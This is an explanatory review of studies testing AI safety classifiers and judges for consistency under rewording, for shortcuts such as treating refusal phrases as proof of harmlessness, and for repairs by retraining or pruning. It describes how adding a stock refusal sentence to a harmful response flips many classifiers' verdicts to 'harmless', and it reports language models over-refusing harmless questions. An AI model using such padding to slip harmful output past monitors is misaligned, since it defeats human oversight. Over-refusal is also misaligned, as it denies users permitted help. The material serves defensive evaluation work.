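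A stricter filter would check the meaning in both directions. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and takes the lower of the two results:

M(x, x′) = min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x))

"Don't let anyone in" implies "Prevent any unauthorized access", so a one-way check could accept the pair. The reverse does not hold, so the two-way check should reject the pair.

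Independent judges can also help check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used one model to reword 285 prompts and two models from other developers to judge the results. Each judge checked that the rewording kept the same meaning and constraints, was in natural English and really changed the wording. Either judge could reject a rewording that failed any of these checks. They accepted 262, and the researchers found no changes of meaning in the 50 they read themselves.

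Checking for a real change of wording matters because filters can also be too strict. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025), a study of inconsistent refusals, warns that filtering can reduce a set to trivial duplicates. A judge that keeps only its highest-confidence pairs will tend to keep those that differ by a word or two, and almost any classifier would pass a test made of those. A filter that is too weak therefore inflates the flip rate by letting in changes of meaning, while one that is too strict lowers it by making the test too easy.

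### Training a classifier to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos used the same kind of paraphrase sets to fix the problem. Their method, consistency training, picks a common target score p̂ for each set and trains the classifier to bring every score pᵢ in the set closer to it. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is the average distance from the target over the n members of the set:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

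Nobody has to label the responses, because the target comes from the classifier's own scores. Training also takes little compute. The researchers kept the classifier's original weights fixed and trained a small number of added ones on a single graphics processor.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the target score that the classifier learns to give every version of a response. If five versions score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, where higher means safer, their mean is 0.53. Training on the mean would teach the classifier to call all five safe, even though it had scored three of them as unsafe. The median is 0.40, so training on the median would teach it to call all five unsafe.

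The researchers' own method, which they call skew-aware, looks at how the scores are spread. It converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculates Bowley's skewness from the three quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

In the example this is about 0.6, which means the scores cluster at the unsafe end and trail off towards the safe end, so the method sets the target at the 25th percentile, here 0.30. It uses the 75th percentile when the scores trail off towards the unsafe end and the 40th when they are roughly symmetric.

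Using the mean as the training target often gave the lowest flip rates, but it pushed scores upwards. The larger classifiers no longer gave any response a confidently unsafe score, and their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses labelled for safety by human annotators, fell by 0.7 per cent on average. Training towards the median also reduced accuracy, while the skew-aware target raised it by 2.75 per cent.

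Training towards the mean moved the classifier closer to always answering "safe", which would make its verdicts trivially invariant to rewording. The loss does not prevent this, because a classifier that gives every text the same score, such as 0.9, has a loss of zero with any of the three targets. The skew-aware target makes a drift towards "safe" less likely, but only a test on labelled responses can show whether the classifier still separates harmful text from harmless text.

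The skew-aware target is not always cautious. If most versions of a harmful response score as safe and only a few as unsafe, the target moves towards the safe majority, and training overturns the few correct verdicts. Consistency training applies the classifier's majority verdict to the whole set, so it improves the results only if that verdict was correct.

One remedy is to add labels to the loss. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model that answers questions about chest X-rays with one loss term for consistency and another for correct answers. The number of questions whose answer flipped under rewording fell from 23 to 7 out of 158. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent, a difference of about three questions.

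### Before and after

Pinneri and Louizos report that their training reduced variation across paraphrases by about 58 per cent. That figure comes from the average that gives the three bands equal weight. Splitting the responses at 0.5 gives a less favourable picture:

| Classifier | Flips among responses scored unsafe | Flips among responses scored safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
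| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, flips became less common among the responses scored unsafe, but in five of the six classifiers they became more common among those scored safe. Because the safe group is so much larger, the overall flip rate may well have risen. With the counts assumed earlier for the larger Llama Guard, 1.2 per cent of all responses flipped before training. The overall rate after training must be at least 1.59 per cent, since that is the lower of the two group rates.

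Training also changed which responses belong to each group. For the smaller Llama Guard, the smallest counts that fit the percentages in the unsafe column are 31 of 39 responses (79.5 per cent) before training and 32 of 87 after it. If those are the real numbers, the flip rate fell because the classifier scored more responses as unsafe, not because fewer flipped. A fairer comparison would use the same responses before and after training.

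The accuracy percentages that Pinneri and Louizos quote are relative to the starting value. In percentage points, the gain was modest, about 1.6 on average, and the smaller Granite Guardian lost 0.1. The average gain shows that, on this test set, the skew-aware method did not make the classifiers more consistent simply by making them less discriminating.

To test whether the effect extended to styles absent from training, the researchers reworded responses in Shakespearean, legal, overdramatic and pirate styles. Before training, these styles flipped far more of the confidently safe verdicts than ordinary rewording did. The rate was 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for ordinary rewording, in the larger Llama Guard, and 49.4 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent, in the smaller Granite Guardian. Some of the increase may come from changes in tone, which are hard to avoid when making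 a sentence overdramatic.

After training, flips among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six classifiers. For the confidently safe ones, where a flip usually means that the service would block something harmless, the results were mixed:

| Classifier | Confidently safe responses that flip in an unseen style |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 13.3% → 17.0% |
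| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Both versions of Llama Guard and the larger Granite Guardian got worse. Because most live traffic is harmless, an operator might reasonably decide against the training based on these figures alone.

Training a classifier like ShieldGemma to be consistent does not teach it what is harmful. Its smaller version had the largest fall in the averaged flip rate in this table, from 35.0 to 6.5 per cent, but both versions had an accuracy of about 48 per cent on BeaverTails before training and 49 per cent after it, no better than chance. Their F1 of about 0.62 on the same set would fit a classifier that calls nearly everything safe. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open classifiers, also found that the smaller ShieldGemma missed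 many harmful exchanges. Tested on 100 in each of 11 categories, it caught none in two of the categories and no more than 58 per cent in any.

The same thing happens in medical imaging. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about X-rays give steady answers and whether those answers depend on the image. The steadiest model changed only 1.5 per cent of its answers when the question was reworded, but in 98.5 per cent of cases its answer was stable and did not depend on the image. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, those with fewer changed answers tended to have more such cases.

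### Confidence and consistency

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the responses it scores at 0.8 are safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that consistency training also improved calibration in four of their six classifiers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by roughly 30 per cent for the two Llama Guards and by about 10 per cent for the two ShieldGemmas. For the Granite Guardians, which had been the best calibrated, the gap grew from 0.047 to 0.089 in the smaller version and from 0.087 to 0.127 in the larger.

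They also tested the reverse by adjusting calibration to see whether flips decreased. They used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39. Flip rates within the bands fell sharply for some classifiers. In the smaller ShieldGemma, the rate for ambiguous responses dropped from 51 to 3 per cent.

Yet the scaling changed no verdicts, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. Every response that flipped before still flips. The scaling only moves responses between bands, which changes the percentage that flip in each. Pinneri and Louizos prove this and confirm that the flip rates on either side of 0.5 stay the same. Flip rates within confidence bands are therefore a poor way to compare classifiers unless a given score means the same thing for each.

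Better calibration can still help an operator identify which verdicts are likely to be unstable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that picks the better of two answers, and reversed the order of the answers. The verdict flipped in 46 per cent of pairs where the judge's confidence was below 0.6, but in only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where it was 0.9 or higher. A service with a classifier like that could send uncertain cases to a slower second check. This would work less well with the untrained Llama Guard, since half of its confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped too.

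### Tests from 2026

Later studies have applied rewording tests to other classifiers and judges, but none repeats Pinneri and Louizos's experiment on the same kind of responses. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* comes closest in its choice of classifiers. It tests five, including Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, on rewordings of 150 harmless prompts taken from collections of questions that sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5 and 92 per cent of the rewordings.

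Those rejections combine two faults, sensitivity to wording and a tendency to block everything alarming, and the second would lead a classifier to reject the originals as well. A second measure in the audit isolates the effect of wording by ranking each original prompt's score among the scores of its rewordings. If wording made no difference, the original would be equally likely to land at any rank. For all five classifiers, the originals' ranks were clearly not spread evenly.

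To correct for sensitivity to wording, Punjabi sets the threshold separately for each prompt, using the scores of its rewordings. This lowered the false positive rate to 11 to 23 per cent, but the range of jailbreak detection rates fell from 36 to 100 per cent to 10 to 42 per cent. Llama Guard 4 detected 42 per cent, while the other four classifiers detected 10 to 14 per cent, close to the lowest level the method allows. For most of these classifiers, this correction removes nearly all of their ability to detect attacks.

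Language models that act as judges seem more reliable when they only have to answer yes or no. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests them by altering the text they judge. In its preliminary results, they were reliable on two safety test sets, HarmBench and FORTRESS, but less so on a set of persuasive essays that they had to grade from 1 to 6.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports the smallest effects: rewording in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose classifiers at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. This is compatible with flip rates of 36 to 75 per cent, because those rates cover a small group of responses and count a response if its verdict flipped anywhere in a set of rewordings. Over all responses, the larger Llama Guard's rate came to about 1.2 per cent under the counts assumed above, even with several rewordings per response.

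## Stock phrases that change a verdict

A paraphrase set keeps every statement in a response, so it can't show whether adding a sentence irrelevant to the policy changes the verdict. The concern is refusals, because language models decline harmful requests in a few stock phrases, usually polite and often apologetic, and classifier training data contains thousands of them. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that several widely used classifiers are more likely to label a response safe if it contains such a phrase, even when the rest of the response is harmful.

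### How refusals came to predict the label

To train a classifier, developers need both harmless and harmful responses to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless ones from a model with safety training, which refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without it, which complies. Feng and colleagues counted the results in two training datasets, WildGuardMix for the WildGuard classifier and GR-Train for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

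| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled "harmless". A rule that called every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would correctly label about 89 per cent of the responses in WildGuardMix and about 93 per cent of those in GR-Train. A classifier can therefore get most training examples right without judging what the response contains. The rule fails when a response includes a refusal but still supplies what the user asked for, and WildGuardMix has no such response labelled "harmful".

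The audit counts responses that annotators labelled as refusals, not responses that contain refusal language. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may include a few words of reluctance, so refusal language may predict the label slightly less well than the table suggests.

### Nine classifiers and a neutral sentence

To find out whether classifiers had learned the rule, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses from test sets and added one of three refusal expressions that are common in WildGuardMix. They left the prompt and the harmful text as they were, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". Any extra sentence might disturb a classifier, so they repeated the test with three control sentences that refuse nothing, one of them an irrelevant fact. They measured the damage as follows:

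detection failure rate = harmful responses that at least one expression turns from "harmful" to "harmless" / all harmful responses

The controls also come in threes, so the two rates are comparable. These are the results on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful responses:

| Classifier | Training data | Failures with a refusal | Failures with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
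| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

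WildGuard's failure rate understates the effect of the refusal expressions, because the denominator includes harmful responses that WildGuard missed even in their original form. It originally caught 67.4 per cent of all the harmful responses, so the refusal expressions reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, from Aegis 2.0, its failure rate was 54.8 per cent.

The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on Aegis 2.0, whose harmless responses are more varied. The controls show that almost any added sentence affects these classifiers about as much as a refusal does. Without the controls, their 5 per cent failure rate would look like a mild case of the same fault. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the controls may hide part of the problem. One control sentence mentions safety, and it caused failures in 3.9 per cent of cases, against 0.7 per cent for the irrelevant fact.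 A sentence about safety may trigger a related shortcut, which would make it a poor control.

Smaller classifiers tend to do worse. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller version's failure rate was 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged over six test conditions. But WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, failed four times as often as Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion, so size explains less than other differences between the families.

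General-purpose language models have a similar weakness when they act as judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 of them which of two responses was safer. One response was a copy of the other with an apology added, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, and eight others also leaned towards it. Command R Plus was almost neutral, while Command R favored the version without the apology.

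Pairs like these exaggerate the effect because they give a judge no other basis for choosing. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Larger judges were not consistently more robust. A vote among three judges with opposing biases reduced the effect but did not remove it. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

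Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human annotators were not necessarily less sensitive to such additions. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that relies on apologies will agree with the annotators for the wrong reason. The same problem applies to any classifier whose test set comes from the same process as its training set, as WildGuard's does.

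### Meaning or familiar words

Feng and colleagues tested whether WildGuard reacts to particular words, as a keyword filter would, by cutting two of the refusal expressions into pieces. With one expression, a fragment that shared words with a refusal but did not express one caused no failures. Two shortened refusals produced failure rates of 4.6 and 10.0 per cent, and the complete sentence produced 21.4 per cent. With the other expression, the rate rose from 7.1 per cent for a bare apology to 37.7 per cent for the full refusal. They conclude that the classifier reacts more strongly the more fully a sentence expresses refusal.

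That is probably right, but the complete sentences are also among the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data, so a classifier that had memorised familiar strings would show the same pattern. The paper's appendix has a better test, which uses three more refusals that are all complete but worded differently. On WildGuard, these caused failure rates of 37.7, 15.0 and 7.1 per cent. If only the meaning mattered, the three rates should have been close. The smaller GuardReasoner's rates were more even, between 10.0 and 18.9 per cent for all six refusals. WildGuard seems to respond both to the meaning of a refusal and to its common wordings.

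Five of the classifiers also report whether a response is a refusal. If a refusal expression changed verdicts only by making the classifier label the whole response a refusal, every wrong verdict would come with a change in that second label. The label changed in 65.5 per cent of wrong verdicts from the smaller GuardReasoner and 18.6 per cent of those from the larger Qwen3Guard, so most of Qwen3Guard's errors must have had another cause.

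Adding a refusal to a response changes its content as well as its wording, because a refusal is a statement. But the harmful part stays the same, and under the policy that part decides the verdict. The invariance condition therefore has to cover both new wording for the same statements and extra statements to which the policy gives no weight. A classifier may handle one and fail at the other. The rewordings that Pinneri and Louizos used could not have exposed a failure on extra statements, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal. Consistency training might even make that failure worse, by teaching the classifier to give rare refusals as much weight as common ones.

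Some extra statements do carry weight. If a policy allows dosage information only with a warning, adding the warning ought to change the verdict.

### Switching off part of the classifier

Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the nine classifiers without retraining them, leaving out the two Nemotron models because they had little to repair. The method searches for the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process it at each position. The method gives every head and neuron a gate that is either open or closed. The gate settings, M, define one version of the classifier, and the reversed settings, 1 − M, define another made of the leftover parts.

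The gates are then adjusted to minimise

L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

The first term is small when the main version gives the right answers, and the second is small when the leftover version reproduces the wrong answers that refusals had caused. The third keeps the leftover version small. The researchers used up to 300 cases in which a refusal had flipped the verdict, and 150 ordinary responses whose verdicts they wanted to preserve. They then permanently switched off the leftover parts, which made up between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the total. The repair takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and the repaired classifier needs no more computing power to run than the original.

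The mean failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent. Feng and colleagues also report that F1 hardly moved, with an average of 75.3 before and 75.0 after. But their figures for F1 and recall also yield the two error rates separately:

| Classifier | Detection failures | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 32.6% → 28.0% | 2.1% → 3.3% |
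| GuardReasoner, 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 25.9% → 23.4% | 3.0% → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 24.5% → 22.0% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 35.8% → 22.7% | 5.6% → 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 37.6% → 22.7% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 23.4% → 26.6% | 4.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 18.8% → 17.7% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

After the repair, the false positive rate rose in all seven classifiers, from 3.7 to 5.8 per cent on average, and more than doubled in both versions of Llama Guard. Those two now classify more responses as harmful, which by itself would make flips to "harmless" rarer. To measure what the repair adds beyond this effect, one could lower the original classifier's threshold until its false positive rate matched that of the repaired one, then count the failures again. The larger Qwen3Guard improved with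 almost no increase in false positives, and WildGuard improved greatly with an increase of about one percentage point.

The classifiers could still recognise real refusals. Across the five classifiers that report refusals, the share of real refusals identified fell from 98.9 to 96.9 per cent, and F1 for refusals fell from 87.1 to 86.6. Recognising a refusal and giving it too much weight therefore seem to depend on partly separate components.

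In WildGuard, switching off only heads left the failure rate at 16.0 per cent. Switching off only neurons cut it to zero, but the classifier then caught only 30.1 per cent of harmful responses. A low failure rate therefore means little without the miss rate.

The repair also worked on BeaverTails, a dataset not used to make it, where the mean failure rate fell from 17.0 to 4.0 per cent. It still worked when the expression appeared elsewhere in the response. However, every test used the same three expressions as the repair. Differently worded refusals had varied fivefold in their effect on WildGuard, so it remains unclear whether the repair works on refusals that were not used to make it.

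### Changing the training data instead

Switching off components is a remedy for a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, but better training data might prevent it from learning the shortcut in the first place. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, some of which offer the user an alternative, explain why the request is dangerous or steer the conversation elsewhere. With such data, a classifier can't identify the harmless responses by refusals alone. The low failure rates of the two Nemotron classifiers fit this explanation, but these classifiers also differ from WildGuard in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same model on both kinds of data. The added Aegis responses are also all safe, so they don't include harmful responses that contain refusal language, which would contradict the shortcut directly.

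Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a controlled version of the experiment on a different shortcut. The classifiers read prompts and tended to pass harmful requests that were worded indirectly. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests that each appeared in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. Qwen3Guard then caught 98 per cent of the harmful requests that the language model would actually have answered, up from 24 per cent. Training on the same data without the extra wordings raised the share only to 42 per cent.

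However, the retrained classifier flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in the same range of wordings removed the false positives on indirect phrasing, and the final version, trained on both kinds, caught 89 per cent. Karne also tried the more usual remedy for false positives, adding harmless requests that look dangerous. This eliminated the gains on other test sets, because the classifier learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harmlessness. The safest additions therefore appear to be examples that vary the suspect feature equally among harmful and harmless requests.

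To remove the refusal shortcut, the training data would need harmful and harmless responses, each with and without refusal language. Producing these responses and retraining the classifier would take more work than closing a few gates. But refusal language would no longer help the classifier predict harm, whereas closing gates requires finding every component that relies on the phrase.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

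*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a four-step automated search for shortcuts that nobody has specified in advance, whereas Feng and colleagues knew what they were looking for.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface features, such as a particular group of words or a length above some limit. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
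2. The software removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each remaining feature goes together with a label more often than chance would allow. The association has to appear again in held-out data.
3. For each surviving feature, it looks at texts that have the feature but not the label that usually accompanies it. If the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does when the feature is absent, the feature may be influencing it.
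4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the feature while keeping the correct label, and a second model checks the label. The feature counts as a confirmed shortcut if the predicted probability of its usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The third step compares two shares, r₁ with the feature and r₀ without it, in groups of n₁ and n₀ texts. With r for the share in both groups together, the test statistic is

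z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

GR-Train has 114 harmful responses labelled as refusals and 20,491 labelled as compliance. If a classifier classified 40 of the refusals (35 per cent) and 4,098 of the compliant responses (20 per cent) as harmless, z for the difference would be about 4.0, well above the 2.33 that corresponds to UNMASK's cut-off.

The same calculation is impossible for WildGuardMix because the first group is empty. The better a feature predicts the label, the fewer counterexamples this step has, so the search could miss the strongest shortcuts unless someone constructs the missing cases. Feng and colleagues constructed them by adding refusals to harmful text.

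It is worth checking the classifier as well as the data, because models don't use every correlation in the data. The search selected ten features from a set of sentence pairs about logical inference and confirmed nine of them in BERT, an older and fairly small language model, but only six in its close relative RoBERTa. The feature with the strongest statistical association was not confirmed in either model, but that test used only 27 rewritten texts and could easily have missed a real effect.

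Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to toxicity, using the CivilComments collection of online comments. They started with 1,695 candidate features, kept ten and confirmed all ten in both models. Six contained words for a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation. The other four included frequent use of "you", interjections and insults. Rewriting comments to remove religious terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 percentage points.

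Insults had the largest effect, 67 points, but they are a doubtful example of a shortcut, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 rewritten comments kept their correct label, but the comments could still have become less toxic, so part of the fall in score may be justified. Many of the edits also removed several features at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single feature. When the researchers removed features one at a time, nine of the ten still had an effect in BERT.

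Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed features to repair the models. They retrained only the last layer of each model, on data in which every feature appeared equally often with both labels. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight groups of people. BERT's accuracy in the worst of these 16 cases rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, slightly above the 70.1 per cent that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand. Its average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent.

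These models judge comments written by people. The study's closest evidence on AI responses comes from RewardBench2, a collection in which each prompt has one preferred response and several rejected ones. Its safety section has the same imbalance as WildGuardMix. The odds that a response was the preferred one were about 25 times higher if it contained apologetic language, and 161 times higher if it contained a refusal and the prompt concerned personal information. The search found this without any hint to look for refusals. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two steps on RewardBench2, so the result describes the data and does not show that any model relies on this imbalance.

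The method can only find features that fit in a line of code. It can list words that often occur in refusals but can't express the idea of a refusal, so it would miss a politely worded refusal that uses none of those words.

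## Same question and vocabulary, different content

Rewording a response or adding a stock phrase tests only the invariance condition. Some sensitivity tests keep alarming words but change what the question means. A stricter test keeps both the words and the question and changes only what the answer says.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. They fall into ten types of 25 questions each, including words with two meanings (a can of coke), figures of speech (killing time) and violence inside a video game. To catch models that answer everything, the researchers also made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, became "kill a person". One version of the language model Llama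 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions, and the researchers attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words.

Qwen3Guard now handles these questions well, but further training can easily bring the weakness back. Karne set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat prompts and found that it flagged 0.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions. After further training on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary ones, it flagged 13.7 per cent, because the ordinary requests didn't contain the alarming words. Training on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings brought the rate to 9.4 per cent. It fell to 4.8 per cent when Karne added harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models' own refusals, which certain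 sensitive words triggered even in harmless requests. Its method, which includes training on harmless requests built around those words, cut such refusals by more than 58 per cent.

Those figures are for prompts. For responses there is XSTest-Response, which *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier of that name, describes as a set of language models' answers to XSTest questions, with labels from human annotators. The paper appears to have swapped its counts of harmful and harmless responses, which it gives as 368 and 78. Lenin and colleagues list F1 scores for 17 other classifiers, taken from the reports on Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral. These are some of them, with two versions of their own:

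| Classifier | F1 on XSTest-Response |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 94.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 93.8 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 93.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, full response | 92.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 89.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, token by token | 87.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 85.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 83.0 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 after its first phase of training | 68.0 |

A classifier that flagged everything would score about 30, so most of these classifiers are evidently doing more than reacting to alarming words. They may still not be judging the content of the response, because XSTest includes both unsafe and harmless questions, and a classifier could do well by recognising the unsafe ones and checking whether the model refused to answer. WildGuard has the highest score, but its developers also made this test set, and more than half of its correct verdicts on another test set flipped when Feng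 and colleagues added a refusal to harmful text.

### Two answers to one question

A matched pair is two responses to the same prompt that have similar vocabulary and length, but only one is harmful. Anything a classifier infers from the prompt applies equally to both, so it has to use the responses themselves to tell them apart.

Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs of responses while developing HaloGuard 2.0. In each pair, one response begins harmlessly and turns harmful partway through, at a point called the onset. The other response stays harmless throughout. The classifier gets a pair right if it flags the first and lets the second finish. The developers finalized the set before generating any corrective training data, and its prompts do not appear in the training data.

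The classifier did badly after its first phase of training. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Verdicts on the pair | Share | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful response (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
| Flagged both | 45.8% | 152 |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% | 134 |
| Flagged only the harmless response (reversed) | 0% | 0 |

The classifier flagged the harmful response in 46 + 152 = 198 pairs, a recall (the share of harmful responses caught) of just under 60 per cent. It flagged the harmless twin in 152 pairs, a false positive rate of 45.8 per cent. It never flagged only the harmless twin, though it would have done so in about 61 pairs if its verdicts on the two twins had been independent. This is evidence that it was doing more than guessing slightly better than chance, which the two rates alone could not show.

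### What the missing reversals mean

Lenin and colleagues conclude that the classifier was judging the prompt, which the twins share. They argue that a classifier that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards.

The prompt probably dominated, but the lack of reversals is poor evidence for that. A classifier that used only the prompt would give both twins the same verdict every time and get no pairs right. If the responses added only random noise to its score, it would reverse about as many pairs as it got right, and the chance of 46 correct pairs with no reversals would be 1 in 2⁴⁶, or about one in 70 trillion. The classifier must have picked up something from the responses that favored the correct verdicts in all 46 pairs.

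The results fit a score made of two parts:

score = a(prompt) + b(response)

If b is always higher for the harmful twin, the classifier never reverses a pair. Both responses cross the threshold when a is high, and neither does when a is low. Only prompts in a narrow band between the two give the correct result. If a also follows a bell curve and b differs by the same amount in every pair, replacing a harmless answer with a harmful one would have raised the score by only about 0.35 standard deviations of the variation in a between prompts.

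A classifier like this ranks every pair correctly but has the threshold in the wrong place for most prompts. Comparing the two scores within each pair would show whether this is happening, but Lenin and colleagues report only the verdicts. If so, subtracting the score each prompt receives before the response begins might fix much of the problem without retraining.

The timing of the flags is better evidence that the prompt dominated. On the harmful responses, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful text began, so in most cases the classifier cannot have been reacting to that text, though it might have been reacting to the harmless opening. Lenin and colleagues therefore also looked at an intermediate version of the classifier on ordinary test sets. After one token of the response, its score was already 0.59 for the responses it would wrongly flag and 0.24 for those it wouldn't.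 It raised 37.4 per cent of its false positives within the first three tokens. One token can carry some information, since "I" often opens a refusal and "Sure" doesn't, but most of the gap probably comes from the prompt.

The first-phase classifier took at least some account of the response on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses to harmful requests. It flagged 84.5 per cent of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones, whereas a classifier that judged only the prompt would have treated both groups alike. The harmless responses are probably mostly refusals, so the classifier may have learned to flag a response when the prompt sounds harmful and the response doesn't refuse. This would not help it distinguish matched pairs, because the harmless response in each pair has the same length and vocabulary as the harmful one and is unlikely to be a plain refusal.

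### Withholding the response

Another way to look for the prompt shortcut is to hide the response and see how well the classifier still does. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 responses from seven open language models to about 6,000 prompts. A language model labelled 3.66 per cent of the responses as harmful. On a sample of 1,050, its labels matched those of two human annotators 95 and 93 per cent of the time. The researchers trained five classifiers on prompts with responses, then tested each with and without the response:

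| Classifier | F1, prompt only | F1, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector | 52.8 | 69.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.3 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 53.6 | 65.5 |
| LAYA | 53.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 13.2 | 80.7 |

A classifier that flagged everything would score about 7, so four of the five scored well above that baseline using the prompt alone. Relying on the prompt is partly legitimate, because some prompts draw harmful answers much more often than others. But more than half of the responses these four flagged because of the prompt were harmless.

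Llama Guard performed very poorly without the response and was the most accurate with it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies on responses because its developers built it to read them. That can't be the full explanation, since WildGuard's developers also built it to read responses, and it still did well on prompts alone. Llama Guard may also have performed poorly because none of its training examples had prepared it for a missing response.

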